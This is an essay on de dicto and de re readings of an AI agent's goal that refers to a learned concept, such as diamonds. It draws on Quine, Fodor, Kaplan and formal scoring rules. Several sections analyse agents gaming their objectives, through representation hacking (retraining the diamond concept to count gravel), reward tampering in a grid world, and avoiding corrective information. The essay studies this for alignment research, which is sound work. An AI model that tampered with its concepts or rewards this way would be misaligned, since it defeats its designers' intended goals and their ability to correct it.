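# De dicto and de re readings of a goal that points at a learned concept

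## Goals that refer to a learned concept

The de dicto and de re readings of a goal are two ways to understand what an agent pursues when its goal mentions something it knows only through a learned concept. Suppose an agent's goal is to make diamonds, and it learned from experience to tell diamonds from other stones. The two readings are equivalent as long as its concept of a diamond stays the same. But a learning agent's concepts change, and the two readings can then lead it to act in opposite ways. Both terms come from the philosophy of language, where they mark an ambiguity in statements about what people believe and want.

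### Planning with a world model

A planning agent predicts the results of several courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. The predictions come from its world model, the part of the agent that represents its surroundings and predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Engineers can build a world model into an agent, but an agent can also develop one that nobody designed.

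Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a broad class of agents this has to happen. They describe an environment by its transition probabilities: for each action, and each state in which the agent might take it, the chance $p$ that a given state comes next. A world model, on their definition, is any set of estimates $\hat{p}$ of these chances whose error stays within some bound. Now take an agent that can handle every goal made up of as many as $n$ subgoals in sequence (with $n$ greater than 1), and whose chance of success never falls short of the best achievable chance by more than a fraction $\delta$. The agent's choices alone then determine a model of the environment with

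$$|\hat{p}-p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p\,(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

In the proof, the agent faces a series of either-or goals. The half it pursues is evidence about which half is more likely to succeed, and with enough such choices an observer can closely estimate the transition's probability. For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ must have a model that gives this probability to within about 0.075.

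The theorem covers finite, fully observed environments with fixed laws, and it does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. It also does not specify how the model divides up the world, so the model could be a table of transition probabilities with no part that corresponds to diamonds.

One working example is Dreamer 4, an agent from Google DeepMind that obtains diamonds in the video game Minecraft. An experienced human player needs about twenty minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get one. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, first trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play to predict the next video frames from the past frames and the player's actions. They then taught the system to imitate the players and to predict rewards. Finally, they let it practise inside the world model's predictions,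 without touching the game. In the real game, the finished agent obtained diamonds in 0.7% of a thousand hour-long episodes, which no earlier agent had done at all from recordings alone.

### Concepts, and goals that point at them

A concept here is a learned part of the world model that sorts things or situations by whether, or to what degree, they fall under it. Nobody has to write the sorting rule, because the model learns it when treating certain things alike improves its predictions.

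Concepts of this sort refer to things a model infers from raw data. A camera records light intensities, for example, and the model infers a tree from them. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn what people value, calls these inferred quantities "latent variables", a term from statistics, and argues that human values are mostly about them. People care about trees, cars and other people, and about whether someone they will never meet is happy. They want the world to actually be a certain way, and would not settle for it merely looking that way. The essay also raises a difficult case, in which a person cares about the happiness of ghosts and the concept refers to nothing in the world.

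People disagree about how far present systems have concepts in any rich sense, and *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) asks what would count as evidence. The mathematics is also unfinished, and *A Test Suite for Concepts* points to large gaps and too much hand-waving between the formulas and the examples. The de dicto and de re readings need only the thin notion of a concept, an internal sorting that can change while the agent keeps running.

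Suppose designers want an agent to make diamonds. They could define a diamond as carbon atoms, each bonded to four other carbon atoms. This is a very good definition, which is why writers on AI often use diamonds as an example. But the agent has to find carbon atoms and bonds in its own world model, and a model trained on video may have no element for carbon atoms at all. If it does have one, the designers must locate it and refer to it, so the definition of "diamond" still depends on the agent's learned concepts of "carbon" and "bond". Human happiness and satisfaction are harder to define than diamonds. Herd, Read and colleagues observe in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that nobody has a physical description of either, and that we may not know exactly what we mean by the words.

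The alternative is a goal pointer, a link by which the agent's goal refers to one of its concepts instead of spelling out what is wanted. In the simplest version, the designers show the agent many diamonds, find the element of its world model that responds to them, and make the agent value whatever that element marks as present. This is attractive because nobody can write the definition, and the model has already learned something that can be used in its place. However, the element they find may respond to pictures of diamonds, or to glitter, and checking for that would take some work.

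This problem mostly doesn't arise in Minecraft, because the game records events. Hafner and colleagues used those records to mark where in the recorded gameplay a player had completed each of twenty tasks, so mining a diamond means whatever the game's code counts as mining a diamond. But during Dreamer 4's imagined practice there is no game to record events, so the agent works to maximise the output of a reward predictor it learned in training. An engineer can still check that predictor against the game's records, but there are no such records outside a game.

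Two links connect the goal to the stones. The goal pointer links the goal to the concept, and the concept refers to something in the world. *The Pointers Problem* is about the second link, specifically which things in the environment, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's head. The choice between a de dicto and a de re reading concerns what happens to the goal when the concept changes.

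The choice of reading matters most for a final goal, meaning one that the agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means. A jeweller wants diamonds in order to sell them, so if she came to count glass as diamond, her customers would soon correct her. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, notes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns more. A final goal serves no further purpose that the agent could check it against. If the concept shifts, the agent has only the goal itself to go by, and what it pursues depends on how the goal is read.

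An agent whose only final goal is diamonds is an idealisation. The essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, which sketches how one might train an AI to value diamonds, does not attempt a pure diamond maximiser, a project it calls "extremely hard and anti-natural". The AI in its story primarily values diamonds. The idealised agent is still better to reason about, because any change in its behaviour must come from its concept of diamonds or its reading of the goal.

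### The two readings

Tom wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county. He may be in love with Anna, and "the prettiest girl in the county" is just one way to describe her. Or he may be a status-seeker who wants to marry whoever is prettiest. We can tell which if a still prettier girl, Beth, moves in next week. If Tom still wants to marry Anna and sees no change in what he wants, his desire was de re, Latin for "about the thing". If he now wants to marry Beth and regards this as the same wish he had all along, it was de dicto, "about what is said".

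W. V. Quine made the ambiguity famous in 1956 with the example of a man who wants a sloop. The man may want a particular sloop, or he may only want, in Quine's phrase, "relief from slooplessness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* warns that the distinction has meant different things to different people, and it separates three conceptions. So anyone who applies the terms to artificial agents has to define them for that use.

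The transfer does involve a stretch. When Beth moves in, the population of the county changes, while "prettiest" goes on meaning what it meant. In the agent's case the stones can stay exactly as they are and the sorting changes. A closer parallel would be one in which nobody moves and nobody's looks alter, but Tom's taste does, so that he comes to find Beth prettier than Anna. Does his wish to marry the prettiest girl follow his taste? The everyday distinction gives no ruling, because it takes the meaning of the description for granted. For an agent with a goal pointer, the two readings answer that question in opposite ways:

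- **De dicto reading:** the agent pursues whatever its concept picks out at the time in question, even if the concept has changed.
- **De re reading:** the agent pursues what its concept picks out now, whatever happens to the concept later.

(The phrase "what its concept picks out now" hides a further ambiguity, since the agent may be misjudging some stones today. The case that follows does not turn on it.)

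### Counting gravel as diamond

Suppose the agent's final goal is for there to be as many diamonds as possible at the end of the year, and a quarry next door holds ten million pieces of gravel. The agent can run its presses and make a thousand diamonds. Or it can leave the presses off and retrain its concept of diamond on pictures of gravel labelled as diamond, until the concept includes gravel.

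On the de dicto reading, the second plan is far better, because the concept will pick out gravel at the end of the year, and there will be ten million pieces of it without the agent having to move any. On the de re reading, the second plan produces nothing, because the concept now picks out diamonds and no new ones will exist, so the agent switches on the presses.

The agent does not have to deceive itself when it chooses. Under either reading, it foresees the same quarry, idle presses and altered concept. The readings differ only over which version of the concept determines what counts, today's or the one at the end of the year. A more accurate world model would therefore not lead the de dicto agent to abandon its plan, and if anything would help it carry out the retraining.

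Herd and colleagues use the term "representation hacking" for this general type of tampering, in which an agent deliberately changes the representations in its world model so that they yield more predictions of value. For example, an agent that values fluffy bunnies might decide to simulate them instead of looking after real ones. Herd and colleagues distinguish this from "motivation hacking", in which the agent rewrites its motivation system. A planner that judges predicted outcomes by its current motivations has, at least in principle, a defence against motivation hacking, though the researchers doubt how practical it is. They hold that this defence does not work against representation hacking, even when the goal is fixed. The gravel case suggests one reason, which is that the agent can change the concept its goal points to without changing the pointer.

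An agent's concepts also shift without the agent intending it. Herd and colleagues call this "representation drift", and give the example of a person who decides that pets should include cows and then protects cows as pets. Fixing the goal in advance doesn't prevent this, because the agent keeps learning afterwards. Herd and colleagues cite a 2016 dissertation by Pärnpuu, in which a diamond maximiser starts with a concept of diamond based on carbon atoms and then learns about quarks.

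The gravel plan is a problem for Bostrom's argument for goal-content integrity, the claim that most agents have an instrumental reason to prevent changes to their final goals. He argues that an agent that keeps its present goals is more likely to act on them later. But the agent that retrains itself on gravel still has, word for word, the goal it started with, which was to have as much as possible of whatever its diamond concept picks out. The argument gives that agent a reason to leave its concept alone only if its goal is read de re, as a goal about the things the concept picked out before the retraining.

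But some changes improve a concept. Suppose the agent's present concept includes cubic zirconia, a clear stone that looks like diamond, and the agent later learns to tell the two apart by how quickly they conduct heat. This would be a concept refinement, a change that makes a concept better at tracking what it already referred to. An agent that keeps gravel out of its concept might also resist this lesson and go on making zirconia. The second question is therefore what an agent on each reading does when it can refine its concept.

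## What a concept can be said to pick out

On the de re reading, an agent pursues what its diamond concept picks out now, which can mean at least three things. Suppose the agent counts a stone as diamond if it is clear, sparkles and scratches glass, and that exactly a hundred stones in the world pass this test today. All are in the agent's drawer; ninety are diamonds and ten are cubic zirconia.

We could say that the concept picks out the particular objects in the drawer, all hundred of them. We could say that it picks out whatever passes the present test, the sorting rule the concept uses today, mistakes included. Or we could say that it picks out the present kind, the real property or kind the concept refers to today, which the present test may misjudge. Here that would be carbon with each atom bonded to four others, assuming that ten impostors in a hundred do not spoil the concept's reference.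 (What makes a concept refer to one kind and not another is a hard question in its own right.)

| Stone | One of the particular objects? | Passes the present test? | Of the present kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond in the drawer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cubic zirconia in the drawer | Yes | Yes | No |
| A clear diamond made next month | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cubic zirconia made next month | No | Yes | No |
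| An uncut diamond with a dull grey skin | No | No | Yes |
| A diamond from the drawer, after the agent has baked it into graphite | Yes | No | No |

An agent that cares about the particular objects has nothing to make, because only the hundred existing stones count. It would do best to lock the drawer. An agent that goes by the present test will make cubic zirconia, which is much cheaper than diamond, and an agent that goes by the present kind will run its diamond presses. We could ignore these differences in the quarry case, since gravel is not in the drawer, fails the test and is not diamond.

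### Which sloop?

The classic treatment of the ambiguity is about particular objects. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, called the wish for a certain sloop "relational" and the wish for any sloop at all "notional", and began by writing them like this:

$$\text{relational:}\quad \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I wish that I have } x)$$

$$\text{notional:}\quad \text{I wish that } \exists x\,(x \text{ is a sloop, and I have } x)$$

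The symbol $\exists x$, which means "there is some $x$ such that", stands outside the wish in the first formula and inside it in the second. A sportsman who hunts lions in Africa usually has no particular lion in mind, though he would if he were after one that had escaped from a circus. Quine points out that Romance languages mark this difference in the verb. Someone looking for "a dog that talks" uses the indicative if they mean a particular talking dog, and the subjunctive if any talking dog would do.

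Quine then found a problem with his own relational formula. In his example, Ralph has glimpsed a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a grey-haired pillar of the community at the beach and is sure he is not a spy. Both are the same man, Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes Ortcutt to be a spy seems to depend on how we describe Ortcutt, but the formula is supposed to be about the man himself. To repair it, Quine treated relational belief as a relation between a believer, an attribute and an object, which holds however anyone describes the object. He treated wishing the same way.

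The goal of making diamonds is notional in Quine's sense. A relational reading would require a particular diamond that the agent wishes to make, and no such diamond exists yet. The goal is notional both for the agent that switches on its presses and for the agent that retrains its concept on gravel, so Quine's distinction cannot explain the difference between them.

### A coat like Bill's

In *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts*, the linguist Janet Dean Fodor (1970) identifies a second ambiguity, independent of Quine's. She asks whether a sentence about someone's wish concerns a particular thing and, separately, whose description of the thing it uses. A description is "opaque" if the person with the wish or belief accepts it, and "transparent" if it may be only the speaker's. Fodor borrows an example from the linguist Paul Postal: "Charley assumed that the book which was burned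 was not burned." Charley's assumption is absurd if the description "the book which was burned" is opaque, but if it is transparent, he is only mistaken about whether the book was burned.

With two independent questions, "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's" has four readings:

| | Charley has a particular coat in mind | Any coat of the right sort will do |
|---|---|---|
| **Charley thinks of it as "like Bill's"** | He wants that very coat, as a coat like Bill's | He has admired Bill's coat and wants one like it |
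| **Only the speaker thinks of it as "like Bill's"** | He wants that very coat, and may never have met Bill | He has settled on a sort of coat, with no idea that Bill owns one |

The reading that matters here, at the bottom right, is unspecific about the coat but transparent about the description. Fodor thinks earlier writers overlooked it or didn't distinguish it clearly. He suggests that Quine may have missed it because his examples use the word "someone", which contains no description that could belong to either the speaker or the person whose desire is being reported.

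Suppose Bill replaces his green coat with a red one. If Charley wanted to match Bill, he will start looking for a red coat. If he wanted the sort of green coat Bill had, he still wants that sort, and the only change is that "a coat like Bill's" no longer describes it well. Charley had no particular coat in mind in either case.

The two agents at the quarry differ in the same way, with "what my diamond concept picks out" in place of "a coat like Bill's" and the retraining in place of Bill's trip to the shop. The de dicto agent pursues whatever the description now fits, like the Charley who wants to match Bill. The de re agent keeps pursuing the property that the description singled out at the start. Fodor was writing about English sentences, not artificial agents, so this is an extrapolation. But it shows what the agents disagree about. Neither wants specific objects, and they differ over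 which property the objects should have.

The de re agent must also keep the property itself, not the collection of things that have the property today. Schwager (2009) makes the corresponding point about Fodor's reading in *Speaking of Qualities*. In Schwager's example, Adrian has seen a green jacket in a catalogue and wants one. Malte, whom he doesn't know, owns one, so it is true that Adrian wants to buy a jacket like Malte's. The standard analysis applies the description "jacket like Malte's" to the actual world, which in effect means that Adrian wants one of the jackets that are in fact like Malte's.

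Schwager's objection is that the thing someone wants may not exist yet. A person who plans to order a piano like your grandmother's doesn't mind if the factory hasn't built it yet. In another example, Mary is looking at the Burj Dubai (since renamed the Burj Khalifa). In this story it has 191 floors and is the tallest building in the world. She doesn't know how many floors it has, but she wants to buy a building with one more. We can truly report that Mary wants to buy a building with 192 floors. But no such building exists, so on the standard analysis she wants to buy a member of an empty collection, which nobody could do.

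The diamonds that the agent is to make are like Mary's building, because none of them is in the drawer today. Schwager adds that the standard analysis would allow an outcome in which the jacket Adrian buys is red, as long as that jacket is in fact green. The baked diamond in the first table is the same sort of case, because the lump of graphite is still one of the hundred objects but wouldn't satisfy anyone who wanted diamonds.

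Some goals do depend on the present objects. Schwager describes a detective, Foyle, who wants to question someone with an office in the left wing of a building, because the people there may have seen a murder. Unknown to him, all the offices in that wing belong to professors of English, so he wants to question an English professor. He would have no interest in an English professor appointed tomorrow, who saw nothing. A goal of guarding the diamonds in a vault would be like Foyle's, while a goal of making diamonds is like Adrian's and Mary's.

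So the dispute is about a property, but the present test and the present kind each supply one. The present test supplies the property of being clear, sparkling and able to scratch glass, which in our example amounts to being either diamond or cubic zirconia. Chemists would not call that property a kind. Schwager gives a grammatical reason to keep properties and kinds apart. Suppose Adrian can't decide between a Burberry jacket and a Boss jacket, and has no idea what either costs. It is still true that he wants to buy an expensive jacket. If his wish were about a single kind of jacket, we should be able to add that Malte wants "such a jacket" too, but in that setting the remark sounds wrong. A wish can therefore be about a property that matches no kind, and an agent that goes by its present test may have a goal of this sort.

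### Fixing a reference and carrying it along

Philosophers of language have studied how a term can get its reference in one situation and keep it in others. Saul Kripke called a term a "rigid designator" if it refers to the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists, and never to anything else. A possible world is a complete way things might have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* gives the example of "Hesperus", a name for Venus, which is also the brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon. If cosmic dust had dimmed Venus, "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" might have described Mars, but Hesperus would still have been Venus. Philosophers often count words for natural kinds, such as "gold" and "water", as rigid too.

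A description can be a synonym for such a term, or it can fix the term's reference without giving its meaning. Kaplan (1977), in *Demonstratives*, devotes a section to this contrast, which separates the present test from the present kind. If "clear, sparkling and scratches glass" is a synonym for "diamond", then cubic zirconia is diamond, and the agent that makes it has made no mistake. If the description only identified the stuff we were talking about, then "diamond" refers to that stuff, and a clear, sparkling stone made of something else is a fake.

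Kaplan also invented the word "dthat", which turns a description into a term of the second sort. The phrase "dthat [the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky]" refers to Venus, because Venus fits the description in the situation where someone uses the phrase. It still refers to Venus when the speaker considers a situation in which Mars is brighter. A de re goal uses a concept to fix what it refers to in the same way. It can be a goal for more of dthat [the kind my diamond concept refers to], or for more of whatever passes dthat [the test my diamond concept uses]. Dthat works equally well with either, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

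For Kaplan, the meaning of a sentence depends on both the context in which someone uses it and the circumstance we are judging. Context matters for words like "you" and "I". When John and Mary each say "I am hungry", they make different claims with the same words. In Kaplan's terminology, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, the words have a fixed "character", while their "content" varies with the context. Two-dimensional semantics is the general study of meanings that depend on two such factors.

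An agent with a changing concept fits this scheme if we let the state of the concept play the part of the context. Write $E(c,w)$ for the set of things in situation $w$ that pass the concept's test when the concept is in state $c$. Let $c_0$ and $w_0$ be today's concept and today's situation, and let $c_w$ be the state that the concept would have in situation $w$. Then the things that count as diamonds in $w$ are

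$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{particular objects:} && E(c_0,w_0)\\
&\text{present test:} && E(c_0,w)\\
&\text{de dicto:} && E(c_w,w)
\end{aligned}$$

If the concept picks out particular objects, they are the same objects in every situation, though a given situation may no longer contain them all. Under the present test, it picks out the stones in each new situation that fit today's rule. On the de dicto reading, it picks out the stones that fit whatever rule the agent would have by then.

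The present kind depends on more than the test, so it needs a second function. Let $K(c,w)$ be the kind the concept refers to when it is in state $c$ and the agent is in situation $w$. We find $K(c_0,w_0)$ once and, in every other situation, count the things of that kind, whether or not they pass any test. The de dicto reading divides in the same way, since an agent could follow either the test the concept comes to use or the kind it comes to refer to, $K(c_w,w)$.

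We can picture $E$ as a grid with a row for each state of the concept and a column for each situation. The present test uses only one row. The de dicto reading uses the diagonal, which pairs each situation with the concept that goes with it. Logicians like such grids because they can then treat contexts and circumstances as the same sort of thing. Kaplan agreed that this was very neat, but thought it hid the different roles of contexts and circumstances and made room for operators he called "monsters". A monster shifts the context itself, so that we interpret words as people in some other situation would use them. He held that English has no monsters, apart from what speakers can do with quotation marks.

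By this standard the de dicto reading of a goal pointer is a monster. An ordinary wish for diamonds, even one that is notional in Quine's sense, stays on today's row, so it isn't fulfilled when jewellers start to call glass "diamond". Kripke makes a similar point about possible worlds: we describe another world with our names, even if its inhabitants use different ones. To report the wish of the agent that retrains on gravel, we would need the quotation marks, because it wants there to be plenty of what it will then call "diamond". The term *de dicto*, Latin for "about what is said", fits this agent more literally than it fits Tom.

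### Storing the present value

The same idea has a compact formal version. In *De Re Updates*, Cohen, Tang and Wang (2021) study a logic of knowledge that borrows an operator from the logic of computer programs. The operator, written $[x:=t]$, gives the variable $x$ the current value of the term $t$. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a model, $w$ a possible world in it, and $\sigma$ a record of what each variable stands for. Write $\sigma_w(t)$ for whatever $t$ refers to in $w$. The rule for the operator is

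$$\mathcal{M},w,\sigma \models [x:=t]\,\varphi \iff \mathcal{M},w,\sigma[x\mapsto \sigma_w(t)]\models \varphi$$

The formula $[x:=t]\,\varphi$ is true in a world exactly when $\varphi$ is true there with $x$ set to whatever $t$ refers to in that world. The variable $x$ then keeps that object when other worlds are considered, although $t$ may refer to something else in them.

One of their examples has two objects and two worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose the objects are stones, and one of them is the prize in a raffle. In the first world, stone 1 is the prize and is in the safe. In the second world, stone 2 is the prize and is in the safe. The agent knows de dicto that the prize is in the safe, because this is true in both worlds. Now suppose that the first world is the actual one, and that we assign the prize to the variable $x$ before asking what the agent knows. Then $x$ stands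 for stone 1 in both worlds. Stone 1 is not in the safe in the second world, so the agent lacks the de re knowledge that $x$ is in the safe.

Cohen and colleagues also add events that change what a name refers to, and these come closest to a changing concept. Suppose Cindy's password is 12 and Dave's is 34, and an event switches them. If we store Cindy's password as $x$ before the switch, $x$ is still 12 afterwards, but if we store it after the switch, $x$ is 34. In symbols, $[x:=t]$ comes before the event in the first case and after it in the second. By analogy, an agent with a de re goal stores the value before its concept changes, while an agent with a de dicto goal looks up the value when it needs it.

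In this logic a name always refers to a single object, and the events change names without changing which objects have which properties. A concept is more like a property than a name, since it applies to many things. To use the operator for a diamond goal, we would have to treat tests or kinds as objects, so that "what my diamond concept picks out" could refer to one of them. We would then have to choose between the test and the kind before storing anything.

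Another result suggests an asymmetry between storing and looking up. Naumov and Ovchinnikova (2023), in *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting*, use one operator for knowledge about a particular individual and another for knowledge about whoever bears a certain name. They prove that neither operator can be defined from the other alone. They then add an operator that means "this is true of whoever has the name here". With this addition, de dicto knowledge can be defined from de re knowledge, but de re knowledge still cannot be defined from de dicto knowledge. These theorems concern what agents know and do not carry over directly to goals. Computer programs have a similar asymmetry, though, because a program that saved an old value can still look up the new one, but it cannot recover an overwritten value that it never saved.

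In Python the two kinds of goal might look like this:

```
goal = model.concepts["diamond"]                   # live reference
goal = copy.deepcopy(model.concepts["diamond"])    # stored copy
```

After the first line, `goal` and the world model share one concept, so retraining also alters the goal if it alters the concept in place, as ordinary neural network training does by adjusting the weights. If retraining instead builds a new concept and gives it the old name, `goal` still refers to the old one. After the second line, `goal` has its own copy of the concept, which retraining doesn't change. An agent's designers could therefore determine how it interprets its goal without meaning to, by how they write the code that updates its concepts.

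The copy also has to be a "deepcopy", because the agent's concept of diamond may depend on its concepts of carbon and bond, or on some learned feature that responds to sparkle. A shallow copy would duplicate only the top-level concept and still refer to the live versions of the concepts it depends on, so the goal would drift whenever one of them changed. To hold the present test fixed, the designers have to copy everything it relies on, which in a neural network could be most of the network.

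Neither line of code stores the kind that the concept currently picks out. A program can contain a rule for sorting stones, but not what makes a stone a diamond. The designers could put a sample stone in a safe and tell the agent to make more of the same stuff, but the agent would still need a way to decide what counts as the same stuff.

### From possible worlds to later states of a concept

The agent's problem concerns different times, but most of this machinery was built to compare possible worlds. It carries over fairly smoothly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "The shortest spy was not a spy." This is absurd if it means that at some past time the shortest spy of that time was not a spy, but surely true if it means that the person who is now the shortest spy was once not a spy. Rigid designation also has a temporal version. If a passing comet outshines Venus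 for a week, "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" refers to the comet that week, while "Hesperus" still refers to Venus. An agent can likewise fix a reference today and keep it until the end of the year.

The step from a changing world to a changing concept is less straightforward. In the spy and comet examples, as in Beth's arrival in the county, the words keep their meanings. The retrained concept fits that pattern only if we treat "what my diamond concept picks out" as a description of the agent itself, which can come to fit something new because the agent has changed.

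That description also assumes that the agent will still have a diamond concept at the end of the year. Temporal rigidity requires the referent to last, so that Venus next week is the same planet as Venus today. The de dicto reading requires the same of the concept. If learning splits the concept into one for clear gems and another for hard carbon, a live reference to "the diamond concept" could refer to either, and the theory of rigid designation doesn't determine which one is meant.

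Judging situations also differs from choosing them. A philosopher who considers a world where Mars outshines Venus does nothing to bring it about. A planning agent considers possible futures in order to pick one, and its own concept may differ between those futures. Semantics can settle which futures would satisfy the goal, but an agent can have a motive to retrain its concept only if it is choosing among them.

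Finally, a concept can have a fixed reference that its user doesn't know. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", names for Venus seen in the evening and in the morning, always refer to the same planet, but astronomers had to discover this. Like early astronomers, or Ralph, an agent might not realise that two of its concepts refer to the same thing. Suppose it learned its diamond concept from pictures of jewellery and its concept of grinding grit from pictures of workshops, and the grit is crushed diamond. If its goal is about the kind that its diamond concept now picks out, every grain counts as a small diamond, but the agent doesn't know this. It might throw out a sack of grit containing millions of diamonds to make room for another press.

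## Three ways to score a plan, with a worked example

An agent that throws out a sack of diamond grit is acting on its best guess about what its goal covers. Every planner has to make such a guess when it scores the predicted results of its plans, and each reading of the goal is a different way of scoring them. If we write the readings as formulas, we can work out what an agent using each one would do if it had a chance to learn that it was wrong about diamonds.

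### The scoring rules

Let $s_k$ be the state of the world at time $k$. Let $C_k(s_k)$ be the number of things in that state that pass the test the agent's concept uses at time $k$, and let $C_{\text{now}}(s_k)$ be the number that pass today's test. Finally, let $K(s_k)$ be the number that belong to the present kind. The score of a plan is then

$$\begin{aligned}
&\text{de dicto:} && \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k(s_k)\Big]\\
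&\text{de re, present test:} && \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_{\text{now}}(s_k)\Big]\\
&\text{de re, present kind:} && \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k K(s_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything that might happen if the agent follows the plan, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. The sum runs over the times at which diamonds count toward the goal. If only the number at the end of the year matters, the sum has one term. The de dicto rule here follows the test that the concept comes to use, which is simpler than following the kind it comes to refer to.

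The agent can compute $C_{\text{now}}$ by running its test, but it can only estimate $K$ from probabilities. A pile of 15 stones with a 70% chance of being diamond adds 10.5 to the score. The estimate will change as the agent learns more, but the quantity it estimates stays the same. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes a related point about Daniel Dewey's proposal for an agent that averages over several candidate utility functions (rules that assign a value to each outcome), weighting each by its probability given the agent's experience. This is equivalent to having a single utility function that never changes.

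These three rules restate the definitions of the readings, but they have close counterparts in research on reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to maximise a numerical reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent whose reward function can change while it is running. A standard agent maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;\Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in force at that time. An agent could instead judge all future states by the reward function in force when it makes its choice, or by the one the designers intended, which it can't see and has to infer. The match with the kind of goal discussed here is loose, since a concept might refer to something other than what its designers had in mind.

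### Two mines

Suppose the agent has time to dig only one mine before the year-end count. Mine A holds 10 stones that are certainly diamonds. Mine B holds 15 clear stones that sparkle and scratch glass, so they pass the current test. These 15 stones all come from the same seam, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that they are all diamonds and a 30% chance that they are all white topaz.

An assayer can find out which. She charges one stone from whichever mine the agent then digs. Her result also corrects the agent's concept, so if the stones are topaz, they no longer count as diamonds. The agent then digs the mine that is better by its corrected concept. The last option is the trick from the quarry, where the agent edits its concept so that 1,000 pieces of gravel count as diamonds, and then digs the gravel.

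| Plan | De dicto | Present test | Present kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dig mine B untested | 15 | **15** | 10.5 |
| Dig mine A untested | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Assay, then dig the better mine | 12.5 | 12.5 | **12.5** |
| Edit the concept and dig gravel | **1,000** | 0 | 0 |

The best score in each column is in bold. With the assay, the agent has a 70% chance of getting 14 diamonds from mine B and a 30% chance of getting 9 from mine A, so the plan scores $0.7 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 9 = 12.5$. All three agents give it this score because every stone counted is a diamond that passes both the old test and the corrected one.

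The agents disagree about digging mine B untested. The 15 stones pass today's test, and if nobody examines them they will still pass at the end of the year. So the first two agents score this plan at 15, and would do so even if the chance of topaz were 99% instead of 30%. The present-kind agent multiplies 15 by 0.7 and gets 10.5.

The de dicto agent edits its concept, as it did at the quarry. If we take that option away, it digs mine B without testing it, and so does the present-test agent. Only the present-kind agent pays for the assay.

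The first two agents have different reasons for refusing. For the de dicto agent, a bad result would mean that 15 stones no longer count. For the present-test agent, those stones would count whatever the assayer found, but a bad result would send it to mine A, which has fewer stones that pass today's test. We could prevent this by giving the agent a stored copy of today's test to keep using after the assay. It would then dig mine B whatever the result, and the assay plan would score 14, still less than 15, because the agent would be giving up a stone for a result it was going to ignore.

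Everitt and colleagues describe a similar three-way split in a small grid world, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward for each type of object is either $+1$ or $-1$. The agent can flip these settings by stepping on certain tiles, and if it visits the user, they change to what the user intended, which is $+1$ for diamonds and $-1$ for rocks. At the start, the settings wrongly reward rocks. Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each type would do:

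- The standard agent sets both rewards to $+1$ and collects everything.
- An agent that judges the future by its present settings, and foresees that they could change, keeps away from both the user and the tiles and gathers rocks.
- An agent that is trying to maximise the intended reward, and knows it can trust the user's correction, visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

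### What information is worth

Two of the agents would turn the assayer away even if she charged no fee. The assay plan would then score $0.7 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 10 = 13.5$ for all three agents, and the first two would still prefer the plan they score at 15. This is odd, because I. J. Good argued in 1967 that free information can never make a rational agent's prospects worse.

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a short version of the proof. An agent that decides now must choose one action to cover every possible answer. If it learns the answer first, it can choose the best action for each. Let $p_i$ be the probability of answer $i$, and let $U(a,i)$ be the expected value of action $a$ if $i$ is the answer. Then

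$$\max_a \sum_i p_i\,U(a,i) \;\le\; \sum_i p_i\,\max_a U(a,i)$$

The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of learning first. For the present-kind agent, the left side is the larger of 10.5 and 10, and the right side is 13.5, so the information is worth 3 stones to this agent. The assayer charges only one.

The present-kind agent pays for the assay only when the information is worth more than the fee. If $p$ is the chance that mine B holds diamonds, the assay is worth $10(1-p)$ stones or $5p$ stones, whichever is smaller. With a fee of one stone, the agent will pay when $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.9. Without an assay, it digs mine A when $p$ is below that range and mine B when $p$ is above it.

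*Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies the same trade-off in a more general form. At each step, the agent decides whether to observe its reward at a fixed cost, and it tries to maximise total reward minus total costs. It observes its reward only because this helps it collect more reward later.

The same motive can stop an agent from interfering with its own senses. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) gives an example in which an agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts the position of what is in effect a switch. The switch may flip at random on every fourth step and otherwise stays put, so an agent that watches it can be right 87.5% of the time. The agent can also make its sensor display whatever it likes. But its score depends on the switch itself, and without watching the switch it would be right only half the time, so it leaves the sensor alone. Hibbard defines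 the agent's utility by a description that has to match some part of its learned model, and accepts that the match may change as the agent learns. If it does, we again have to say whether the old match or the new one counts.

Good's argument doesn't apply to the other two agents because each breaks a different assumption of the proof. One of these is that learning the answer doesn't itself change the value of an action. In Schwarz's counterexample, someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first read a summary that names the villain. The summary would spoil the novel, so it is rational not to read it. The de dicto agent is in the same position. If the stones in mine B are topaz, digging them is worth 15 to the agent as long as it never finds out, and nothing if it does.

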